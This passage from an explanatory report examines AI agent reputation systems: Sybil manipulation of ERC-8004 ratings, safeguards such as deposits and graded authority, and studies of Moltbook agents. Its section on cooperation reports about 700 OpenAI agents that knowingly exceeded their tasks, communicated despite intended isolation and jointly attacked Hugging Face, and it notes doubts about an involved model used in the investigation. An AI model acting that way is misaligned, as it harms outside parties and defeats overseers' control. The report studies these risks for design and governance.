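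- The Reputation Registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number and can have two tags that say what the number measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a file with evidence.
- The Validation Registry is meant for more rigorous checks of an agent's work.

Anyone who pays a transaction fee can leave feedback. An agent's owner and authorised operators cannot rate it from their own accounts, but they can easily create another account to do so.

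The Reputation Registry has a function that calculates an average for whichever reviewers and tags the user selects, but it does not give agents an official score. The standard warns that including all reviewers makes the average vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Other services are expected to select reviewers and calculate better scores.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the first two registries on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. Their data run from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026, and they revised the paper in October. The table summarises their findings. "Flagged" reviewers are those their Sybil test picked out.

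| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

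### Registered agents that may not exist

The three blockchains had 173,473 registrations, but most did not lead to a usable agent. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of entries had never linked to a registration file. On BSC, 79 per cent had a valid file, but few files listed a service. Many descriptions were copies, and one template advertising a trading agent accounted for 49,187 entries, almost all on BSC.

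The study's abstract describes the services of the remaining 3 to 15 per cent as live. However, Xiong and colleagues checked only that the registration file was available, had the correct type and listed at least one service. They did not require agents to respond to a request, so the share of working agents may be lower.

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar pattern among the first 10,000 agents. Owners registered all of them within eight hours on 29 January 2026, and ten accounts owned just over half. Of 2,144 links to registration files, only 72 led to a readable file.

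Bulk registration can be legitimate. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different accounts. A platform may also reserve identities for agents it plans to launch later. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents a buyer can hire.

### Four conditions for a useful score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before buyers can rely on it:

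- The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the score wherever an attacker wants.
- Each rating must come from a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the score must cost more than the attacker can gain from it.

They found that an average taken from the Reputation Registry met none of them.

The ratings used different scales. Some reviewers recorded marks out of 5 or 100, while others recorded whether an agent had responded or how many dollars it had earned. Selecting a single tag did not make the ratings comparable. Half of the 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum were 4 or lower, but a quarter were 86 or higher, probably because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. Averaging the raw numbers from a 4 out of 5 and an 86 out of 100 gives 45, although both reviewers were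 satisfied.

A single rating could also change an average completely, because the registry accepts numbers up to 10³⁸. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target t by submitting

(n + 1)t − nm.

For example, if LinguaBot had 20 ratings averaging 80, one rating of 395 would raise its average to 95. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to 0.

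Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would make the attack harder. Raising LinguaBot's average from 80 to 95 would then take 60 perfect ratings. But most agents had only a few ratings, and an agent with a single rating of 80 needs one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Across tags that seemed to use a hundred-point scale, the typical agent could reach 90 with one additional rating of 100. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

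Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7 and 100 per cent of feedback records included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task to show that an interaction had taken place. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever paid anyone with the method that agents commonly use there. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, so a missing payment does not prove that a review is fake. Stronger evidence is that 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, which makes it hard to see how most reviewers would have found a service to use.

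The median cost of moving an agent's average past 90 was 0.27 cents on Base, 0.42 cents on BSC and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues found that agents on Base had received a median of 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of the attack there. The payment figure covers only agents whose payments they could identify. An attacker would not necessarily gain as much as the agent had earned, but when an attack costs a fraction of a cent, almost any gain makes it worthwhile.

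These results are less damning than they first appear, because the standard warned against relying on a plain average of all ratings. However, the services that were supposed to judge reviewers had not yet developed, and any such service will have to start from the same unverified feedback.

### How the study flagged Sybils

A new blockchain account normally needs money for transaction fees, so someone has to send it a first payment. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer. If account A funded reviewer B and B funded reviewer C, they put B and C in the same group. They also combined data from the three blockchains, so two reviewers with the same first funder on different blockchains ended up in one group. They ignored funding from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) because many unrelated people may use the same one.

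They then examined how the groups behaved, using three measures:

- Fan-out is the number of different agents a group rated divided by the number of ratings it gave. A low value means that the group concentrated on a few agents.
- The repeat share is the proportion of ratings in which a reviewer rated an agent it had already rated.
- The effective number of scores shows how varied the ratings were. It is 1 if every rating is the same and 4 if a group uses four scores equally often.

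If p is the share of ratings with a particular score, the effective number of scores is 2ᴴ, where H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all scores.

On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder gave 90 ratings to only three agents. The fan-out was 3/90, or 0.033, and the repeat share was 0.70. The effective number of scores was only 1.7, because 89 per cent of the ratings were exactly 100.

On the BSC blockchain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who gave 312 agents 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all feedback there. On average, each reviewer rated the same agent about eight times. The group once submitted 6,295 ratings within 24 hours.

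The clearest case was on Base, where one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them made no further transactions. The Sybil test ignored funding from contracts, so it could have missed these accounts. The researchers found them by tracing who had operated the contract.

### How reliable the flags are

Shared funding is good evidence that accounts may have the same operator, but it isn't proof. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from the same account. Xiong and colleagues do not mention excluding exchange accounts, so their test may have grouped unrelated customers of one exchange. A platform that gives its users a small starting balance would create the same pattern. The test can also miss Sybils if their operator funds each account from a different source.

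The study's payment data raise a similar doubt. On Base, 770 feedback records claimed proof of payment, and 713 of them came from flagged reviewers. But 669 of the 770 contained a code that matched an actual payment, so at least 612 of the flagged reviewers' records referred to a real payment. The operator may have paid its own agents to make the reviews look genuine, or the reviewers may have been real customers whose accounts had a common funder. The funding data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

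Nobody has checked a sample of the flagged reviewers against their true owners, so the test's error rate is unknown. The figures of 59 to 91 per cent are best read as the share of reviewers with linked funding, many of whom probably acted together. The evidence for coordination is strongest where the reviewers' behaviour also matched, as in the three groups above.

Liu found that one account had written 645 of the 980 feedback records in the dataset on the first 10,000 agents. The account could belong to a monitoring service, since common tags in the data concern whether agents are online. Liu therefore treats such concentration as a reason for closer examination and does not call it malicious. Even if the account is harmless, a buyer would be wrong to count its records as independent opinions.

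Removing all flagged feedback left 86.8 per cent of the rated agents on Base, 77.9 per cent on BSC and 15.8 per cent on Ethereum with no feedback. For Ethereum agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback had raised their averages by a median of 11 points. The increase was larger, at a median of 15.9 points, among those with a valid file and a listed service, which were the agents a buyer was most likely to consider.

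On Base, flagged reviewers rated almost every rated agent, including 98.5 per cent of those without a registration file. This looks more like automated mass rating than an attempt to promote particular agents. On BSC, flagged feedback lowered the median score by 9.1 points among agents that also had unflagged feedback. The study did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

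### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to ERC-8004:

1. Define a standard test of whether an agent is active, and hide inactive entries from searches.
2. Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and create one standard tag for overall quality.
3. Use a median or an average without extreme values, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
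4. Require each rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task, or at least show separately how many ratings do.
5. Make influence more expensive when more is at stake, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer can lose.
6. Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and limit the influence of each group.

Fixed scales and limits on repeated ratings would be easy to introduce and would stop the crudest attacks. Requiring payment would help less than it seems, because an operator that buys from its own agent gets most of the money back. It would work better if reviewers' influence depended on the fees they had paid, which the operator cannot recover. Grouping reviewers by funder could penalize unrelated reviewers who use the same exchange, and attackers could learn to use several sources of money, so the groups are safer to use for limiting influence than for excluding reviewers.

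Some developers have adopted parts of these ideas, but their fixes protect only the people who use them. Nuwa, a modified version of the standard, limits ratings to between 0 and 100. Helixa, a service, ignores the plain average and calculates its own score for agents on Base.

The researchers also sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised the paper after the team commented. They found no Validation Registry on the main networks during the period they studied. Liu likewise describes that part of the system as immature and not yet meaningfully in use. Neither dataset extends beyond May 2026, so neither shows whether the registry has come into use since.

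### A checklist for auditors

An auditor can test most reputation systems with the following measurements:

1. The share of listed agents that complete a simple test job.
2. The share of ratings that refer to a verifiable job or payment involving both the rater and the rated agent.
3. The range and median of the ratings under each label, to check that raters use the same scale.
4. The number of false ratings needed to move a typical agent past the score that buyers require, and what they would cost compared with the possible gain.
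5. The share of all ratings that comes from the largest rater and from the largest group of linked raters.
6. The fan-out, repeat share and effective number of scores for each linked group.
7. The share of agents that still have a score after the auditor removes ratings from linked groups.
8. The correlation between raters' errors on jobs of known quality, and the effective number of independent raters.
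9. Each agent's success rate on recent and valuable jobs, compared with its full record.
10. The change in a language-model rater's scores when the auditor removes text that is not part of the work.
11. The share of good hiring decisions with and without staged attacks, including attacks by agents that first build up a good record.

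## Deciding how much a reputation may authorise

A score has an effect only when someone uses it to decide, for example, whether to hire LinguaBot, whether to check its work or which files to let it open. To offer a contract, the assistant needs a success probability above 0.8. LinguaBot's two successful contracts give it a Beta score of 0.75, so hiring it would lose the assistant 2.5 per job on average.

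### What a check is worth

Suppose the assistant can check each translation before anyone uses it. The check costs 1 and catches 90 per cent of the faulty translations, which the assistant rejects without paying for them. It never rejects a good one. The average result of hiring LinguaBot is then

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 5.5.

The assistant would need a translator that is right 91 per cent of the time to gain as much without checking. A more precise score for LinguaBot might not help, because if its true success rate is 75 per cent, the score would only confirm that the assistant should not hire it without checking its work. Better scores are worth more in a market where 15 translators never fail and five always do. Perfect information about the translators is worth 10 per job there, and checking the work of one chosen at random is still worth 5.5.

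With the check, the average result for a translator with success probability p is 14p − 5. The assistant's best decision depends on p as follows:

| Probability of success | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Don't hire |
| 0.36 to 0.97 | Hire and check |
| Above 0.97 | Hire without checking |

A newcomer with a Beta score of 0.5 falls in the middle band and brings an average gain of 2, so checking also gives unknown translators a way into the market. A translator needs about 34 contracts without a mistake to reach 0.97 and no longer be checked.

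These figures depend on an accurate check. A language-model judge that passes half the bad translations and rejects 5 per cent of the good ones would reduce the gain with LinguaBot from 5.5 to 1.1.

The assistant should also keep checking some of a translator's work after it passes 0.97, because the operator could otherwise switch to a cheaper model unnoticed. Occasional checks are enough to deter this if the operator has a lot of business to lose. If a lasting name is worth 18 to the operator and a careless translation saves it 2, checking one job in eight makes carelessness unprofitable. But occasional checks miss most honest mistakes, so they suit only translators that make few.

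### What reputation leaves uncovered

Reputation works best against faults that happen often and that buyers notice quickly. Suppose an agent with access to a client's files deletes them once in 1,000 jobs, at a cost of 20,000 each time. The average loss is 20 per job, twice what a correct translation is worth. Yet the agent has a 90 per cent chance of deleting nothing in its first 100 jobs, in which case its record would look perfect.

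Jobs that risk large losses also require longer records than most agents have. If a faulty contract cost 4,000 instead of 40, the hiring threshold would rise to 0.9975, and a translator would need 399 flawless contracts to reach it. Even then, the operator might be waiting for a job valuable enough to be worth cheating on. If the harm is irreversible, a bad rating can only warn later buyers.

People rarely rely on reputation alone for such work. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that builders post performance bonds, doctors carry liability insurance and financial traders deposit money to cover possible losses. The table compares the main options for agents.

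| Measure | What it covers best | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Frequent, visible faults by agents that want more work | Rare, large or irreversible losses |
| Inspection | Faults that a checker can see before anyone uses the work | Hidden faults and damage done during the job |
| Escrow | The fee, if the work is missing or visibly bad | Losses larger than the fee and faults found after payment |
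| Deposit | Cheating that gains less than the deposit | Larger gains and honest mistakes |
| Insurance | Losses too large for the buyer to bear, up to the policy's limit | Harm that money cannot repair |
| Access limits | Damage outside the task | Damage within the task |
| Legal liability | Large losses caused by an operator that the victim can find | Operators that are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay |

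In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment and releases it only when the work meets agreed conditions. Hua and colleagues consider escrow enough for jobs where the buyer risks only the fee. For jobs where the agent needs the buyer's money before anyone can judge the result, such as currency trading, they add insurance. An underwriter estimates the risk, charges a premium and promises compensation for specified failures. The underwriter may also require the agent's side to post collateral, which it keeps if the agent fails.

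This division underestimates some losses. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as a job where only the fee is at risk, although they also say a filing error can lead to penalties and legal disputes. The division also underestimates the loss from a contract translation, since the buyer could get the whole fee back and still lose 40 by acting on the translation.

Insurance doesn't make a bad hire worthwhile either. Without a check, LinguaBot's mistakes cost the assistant an average of 10 per job, so an insurer would have to charge at least 10, more than the 7.5 the assistant gains on average from correct work. With the check, the average loss from mistakes falls to 1. If an insurer charged 1.3 to cover them, the assistant would gain 5.2 per job instead of 5.5, but would no longer risk losing 40 on a single contract.

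Deposits address deliberate cheating. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as capital that an agent can cash in by betraying its clients once. A better or longer record brings in more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. The agent stays honest only if

gain from betrayal < future business lost + cost of starting again + deposit.

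A lasting name worth 18 therefore cannot by itself deter an operator from stealing 100 on a job, but a deposit of 82 could cover the difference. Gatta and colleagues add that deposits also make honest work more expensive, which may affect how much effort the agent puts into it.

Access limits are often the easiest protection to apply because they don't require predicting how an agent will behave. An agent that only has permission to read one contract cannot delete the client's files, whatever its record. But it can still leak the contract, because it has to read it to do the job.

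Legal liability can cover the largest losses. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed set of rules for economies of autonomous agents, claims that identity, reputation and legal enforcement are all insufficient for agents that may be pseudonymous, temporary or spread across jurisdictions. This is a good reason to keep anonymous agents away from dangerous jobs, but a weaker objection to liability where a buyer can insist on a named operator with assets or insurance.

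### Graded authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes giving agents more freedom as their reputation improves. Agents that have earned little trust would face limits on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation would work with little intervention. Each client would set its own threshold for trust.

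An agent's permissions would depend as much on the task as on the agent. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo, but for critical work, such as health care, it would receive access only for the duration of the task, and a person might have to approve that access. Before delegating a job, the client would divide it into parts small enough to check. If an agent passes part of its work to another, it could pass on only the permissions needed for that part. The system would automatically withdraw an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly fell.

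Under that last rule, a competitor that lowered LinguaBot's score with false complaints could also cut it off in the middle of a job. It would be safer to pause only the riskiest permissions until somebody had examined the complaints.

Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for specific skills, such as translating legal documents. They would also assess how an agent works, including whether it follows safety procedures. Specific credentials stop a record of translating menus from counting towards contracts, but an agent can still choose the easiest contracts. Clients could reduce this by assigning some jobs at random or recording each job's difficulty.

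Another weakness of graded authority is that if trusted agents face fewer checks, their records gain less new evidence just as they begin to handle more valuable work. An operator planning a betrayal would wait for that moment. The limits on access and job size should therefore rise more slowly than the number of checks falls.

In AgentReputation, a design by Chishti and colleagues, a policy engine uses an agent's separate records for each kind of work to set its permissions. The engine ranks candidates, controls which data and tools they may use, and sets the deposit and the amount of checking. In one example, a program controlling $10 million needs a security check. An agent with many bug fixes but little security experience would be rejected or have to post a large deposit, while an agent with 30 security checks would post only a standard one. The first agent could build a security record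 through less risky jobs that experts review.

Chishti and colleagues also suggest that a deposit could improve an agent's reputation, especially a newcomer's. This mixes two kinds of evidence, because a deposit shows that an operator can afford to lose money, while a record shows how well its agent works. *AgentCity* separates them by forbidding agents to buy, trade or transfer reputation. A client can still consider both the deposit and the record when deciding how much to authorise.

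### Which parts have evidence behind them

Neither *Intelligent AI Delegation* nor AgentReputation has been tested. Hua and colleagues simulated their payment scheme, but they supplied the risk figures themselves, so the simulation can show how payments and compensation behave under given risks, but not whether an insurer could estimate those risks for real agents.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built part of a similar system, with software that looks for signs of malicious behaviour, updates reputations and can restrict an agent's permissions or take its deposit. They tested the detector on six kinds of attack among agents that all ran on the Qwen3-8B model. Its F1, the combined measure of detection accuracy used for Cairn, was on average 15.0 per cent higher than that of R-Judge, which uses a language model as judge, and 16.6 per cent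 higher than AgentMonitor's.

The system also recorded most decisions in under a fifth of a second. But the timing starts only once 128 records have arrived, so in a network that produces one record per second, the oldest would already have waited about two minutes. The experiments did not test the central claim of graded authority, that restricting agents with poor reputations prevents harm.

Existing protocols supply only some of the necessary safeguards. According to Tomašev and colleagues, an agent using Google's A2A protocol can report a task as complete without built-in proof. The Model Context Protocol has no built-in way to narrow a tool's permissions, for example to reading certain files. AP2, a payment protocol for agents, lets an owner sign a spending limit, but it neither checks the work nor holds payment until somebody has checked it.

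A useful experiment would give the same agents the same jobs under fixed permissions and under permissions that change with reputation, then compare the losses. It should include agents that behave well until they gain more access. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing whole chains of delegated work, including registration, permissions and payment, and reporting separate results for each instead of one trust score.

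### Leaders and chains of failure

Rules that make sense for one buyer can put newcomers at a disadvantage across the network. Under the thresholds above, a buyer gains an average of 8.6 from hiring a translator with 34 flawless contracts without a check, but only 2 from hiring a newcomer with a score of 0.5 with a check. An equally good newcomer would have to offer terms worth 6.6 more per job to compete. *AgentCity* would widen the gap by paying agents with better reputations more and excluding those below a minimum.

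Graded authority adds another barrier for newcomers, because agents can earn a record with valuable jobs only if somebody gives them valuable jobs. Supervised trials would help, but each buyer has a reason to let others pay for them. A platform could spread the cost by adding a small fee to every job.

Leaders can also do more damage when they fail. Many buyers rely on them without checks, and other agents build on their results. Suppose a contract passes through five agents, each of which is right 95 per cent of the time and passes on any earlier mistake. Each agent is well above the hiring threshold of 0.8, but the chance that the whole chain is right is

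0.95⁵ = 0.77,

so relying on the result loses money on average. One check at the end, costing 1 and catching 90 per cent of faults, turns this into a gain of 5.8. Checking and correcting every step would cost 5 and bring a gain of only 3.8. But a check at the end comes too late if an agent in the middle has already made a payment or sent the contract to somebody.

When agents hire other agents in a chain, the assistant may have a contract only with the first. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent be responsible for the work of the agents it hires and pass on signed reports about them. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must accept responsibility for everything later in the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Accepting responsibility means little if the operator cannot pay, so a firebreak should also require insurance or a deposit large enough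 to cover the possible loss.

Many chains can fail at once when their agents share a base model. An insurer that covers 1,000 translators might expect claims to be spread over the year, but if the translators all run on the same model, one faulty update could cause most of the claims in the same week. Automatic replacement can spread the failures further by moving jobs from failed agents to others that cannot handle them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods before agents bid again and slower changes in reputation after a failure.

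### When agents cooperate against outsiders

Agents can also cooperate to harm others, for example by fixing prices or blacklisting a competitor. Their ratings of each other would not reveal this, because they benefit from it.

The clearest evidence of large-scale cooperation against an outsider comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

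About 700 agents joined the attack, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. They were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, and the test's developers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents divided up the work, and one coordinated many of the others. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to produce information for the rest. Together, they achieved things that no single agent could have.

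The investigation has important limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and shared about 1,300 transcripts, and some of the agents' communication was missing. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and these were often unreliable. As Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains, they used GPT-5.6 Sol heavily, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

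The incident shows that willingness to help peers is a poor test of whether an agent deserves more authority. If the agents had rated one another on helpfulness, those that contributed most to the attack might have earned the best scores. Before granting authority, an auditor should also check how agents treat parties outside the group and whether they stay within their instructions. The agents in the incident all had the same operator, and Wijk and colleagues do not describe any reputation system among them, so it is not evidence of how rated agents with different owners would behave.

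### Who should govern

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three settings. Inside one organisation, the operator knows each agent directly. In a federation, members rely on a shared agreement. In an open network, participants can judge agents only by their behaviour, which is easy to manipulate, and the public infrastructure for verifying claims and identities does not yet exist. The choice of who should govern therefore matters most in open networks.

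Platforms are well placed to enforce rules. Gatta and colleagues note that platforms can exclude cheats, keep transaction records and ask for verified payment details or business credentials. But a platform that earns a fee on every job has a reason to be lenient with its busiest agents.

Chishti and colleagues argue that no single organisation can be trusted to keep the records in a decentralised market. Digital signatures show who wrote an entry, but they don't stop whoever runs the log from deleting it. A blockchain would prevent that, and an open protocol would also let agents take their records to another platform. However, a permanent record can also preserve false ratings. Xiong and colleagues explain that ERC-8004 was meant to use client feedback for small jobs and stronger proof for large ones, but the main networks they studied lacked the part for stronger proof.

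Operators know the most about their own agents and can restrict them without anyone else's agreement. The assistant's operator can decide that no translator may see more than one contract, whatever its score. But an operator has less reason to prevent harm to others, and the July incident shows that control can fail even when one company runs all the agents.

Hu and colleagues propose that authorised state regulators, alone or as a group, calculate reputations, settle disputes and withdraw permissions. Regulators could enforce penalties, but agents would have to submit their prompts and responses to the regulator's database. A translation agent, for example, would hand over its clients' contracts. A regulator could avoid this by requesting records only after a serious complaint.

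Operators seem best placed to set limits for ordinary jobs because they know how much a mistake would harm them, but they should not have the final say on risks to outsiders. Tomašev and colleagues propose mandatory checks for work such as financial transactions and handling health data, since competition otherwise rewards agents that skip expensive ones. A platform can impose these checks on its own members, but only the state can impose them on operators who would otherwise move to a more permissive platform.

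Serious incidents also need investigators who are independent of the operator. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether copies of a model colluded, whether training encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. In July's case, the investigators had access because OpenAI invited them. If they had a legal right of access, the next investigators would not need an invitation.

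## Describing agent networks without human assumptions

Investigators, regulators and buyers rely on descriptions of what agents did, and these often use words such as "trust", "gossip" and "community" that carry assumptions about people. Anthropomorphic framing means describing machines in terms of human motives and relationships, then reasoning as if the machines had them. The best-documented example comes from Moltbook, the discussion site for agents where Chard and colleagues tested Cairn.

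Moltbook works like the forum site Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 and said that his AI assistant wrote all the code, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate its owner's computer. Meta announced on 10 March that it would buy the site, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported. A Meta spokesperson praised the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents, according to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026).

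Early observers saw Moltbook as much more than a directory. The Independent's *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook* reports that Elon Musk spoke of the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI could surpass human intelligence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was enthusiastic at first but later called the site a "dumpster fire". According to the headline of Huamani's *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026), agents were founding a religion and plotting to overthrow humans. One thread that attracted attention, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*, included a complaint that humans had used agents as slaves.

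Many accounts, including some by researchers, also assumed that the agents acted alone. The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone* described more than a million agents talking "without any human involvement". *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interactions, and *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes the agents as highly autonomous, citing earlier studies.

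### Who was behind the accounts

A Moltbook post looks the same to readers whether it comes from a language model that chose its own subject, a model that a person told to write about that subject, a simple script, or a person. People can post because the site accepts posts from any program with an account's key.

People posed as agents on Moltbook. TechRadar reports that a badly configured database exposed the keys of 1.5 million agents within days of the site's launch, so anyone could have posted under their names. Humans staged a famous post that urged agents to invent a secret language, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. *The Moltbook Illusion*, a preprint by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, examined the site's first weeks and found no viral phenomenon that had started with a clearly autonomous agent, according to Exame's *Quem decide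 o que a IA publica?* (2026).

People probably did not write or order every post. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments and argue that nobody could have directed so many one by one. But scripts could have sent many of them. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found an account with 58,995 posts and comments and a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them, so software must have sent these in batches.

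Estimates of how many people were involved also conflict. De Marzo and colleagues cite the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 operators behind 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to agents, almost all of them to a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Both counts can be right, because the second covers only agents with a linked X account. Those X accounts may also belong to fewer than 106,916 people, since one person can open many accounts and about 71 per cent of these had a default picture and no biography.

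De Marzo and colleagues counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented on the site by 6 October 2026. About 124,000 were active in the busiest week of the launch, but weekly activity has since fallen by more than 90 per cent. Exame reports that on 1 October the site listed 2.92 million registered agents and had linked 214,000 of them to a verified human. Ten accounts wrote 52 per cent of the 12,225 posts Exame sampled from June to September, whereas the top ten wrote 6 per cent in the viral phase. The share of posts that mentioned consciousness or existence fell from 5.4 to 1.1 per cent, while the share about building agents rose from 15.7 to 27.6 per cent.

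### A checklist every 30 minutes

Zerhoudi and colleagues asked whether agents used Moltbook's social features the way people use similar features on other platforms. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days and compared them with published figures for platforms used by people.

| | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Links between two members that went both ways | 3.3% | 22% to 60% |
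| Threads in which the author of the post commented | 8.6% | 30% to 40% (Reddit) |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10% to 20% (Reddit) |

A link here means that one agent responded to another. There were 1,151,825 links, and in 18,855 pairs each agent had responded to the other. Each pair contains two links, so the share that went both ways is

2 × 18,855 / 1,151,825 = 3.3%.

Some of these comparisons are rough. The 22 per cent for human platforms describes who follows whom on Twitter, not who replies to whom. The data also lack some replies deep in long threads, which would make agents look less responsive than they were. But these problems can't easily explain such a large gap, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar figure of 2.9 per cent in a dataset covering the first month.

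Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that in 85.6 per cent of threads with comments, no comment ever received a reply. The typical thread had only two commenters, so this figure is less damning than it sounds. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2 per cent of discussions with at least 25 comments were completely flat.

Authors that never returned to their posts were probably following their instructions, rather than being rude or losing interest. An OpenClaw agent that joins Moltbook downloads a file called heartbeat.md from the site every 30 minutes and carries out the steps in it. Until about 1 March, those steps did not include checking the agent's own posts for replies. They also did not include upvoting good posts, though another file recommended it, and few agents upvoted comments.

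Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to compare behaviour before and after six changes. The first, a limit on comments in January, had no visible effect. The table shows the other five.

| Date | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | The share of posts with a comment fell from 90 to 32 per cent |
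| 8 February | Limits on what new agents may do in their first 24 hours | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | A puzzle before publication, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, with an instruction not to post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

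These comparisons have no control group, and other things changed at the same time. Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83 per cent, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, because total posting also fell sharply. If the share had stayed at 40.5 per cent, there would have been about 4,700 such posts a day, so the ban itself accounts for perhaps 560 of the daily drop of 19,888. The drop in March also followed an unusual surge, and posting remained above its level before 25 February.

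The limits on new agents provide the clearest evidence, since activity dropped sharply in exactly the group they covered. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the stated limit of three, so some got around it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow explicit steps and ignore general advice, but one result doesn't fit. The March checklist made replying to activity on one's own posts the first priority, yet the share of threads in which authors took part went from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. The data cover only four days after the change, which may be too few for an effect to appear.

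The researchers also assume human reading and writing speeds. The median first comment arrived after 55 seconds, which they call too fast for reading a post and composing a response. But a language model can do both in a few seconds, as they say elsewhere. The low word overlap between comments and posts is better evidence that the agents weren't reading and responding. The paper gives this overlap as 3.2 per cent in one place and 0.69 per cent in another.

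### Why popularity looks the same

De Marzo and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that Moltbook shares many statistical patterns with human forums and suggest that agents may show complex collective behaviour like that of human groups.

One of these patterns is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most posts get little attention and a few get an enormous amount. Among posts with at least 100 comments, the number with n comments was roughly proportional to 1/n^2.22, so posts with 1,000 comments were about 166 times rarer than posts with 100. On Reddit the exponent is 1.7 to 1.9.

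A very simple program can produce such a pattern. Suppose it adds comments to a forum one at a time, and a fifth of them go to posts that have none. For each of the others, the program picks an existing comment at random and puts the new one under the same post. Posts with many comments therefore attract more of them, just as popular translators attract more jobs. In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon analysed this kind of process. If p is the share of comments that go to posts without any, the exponent is

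1 + 1/(1 − p) = 1 + 1/0.8 = 2.25.

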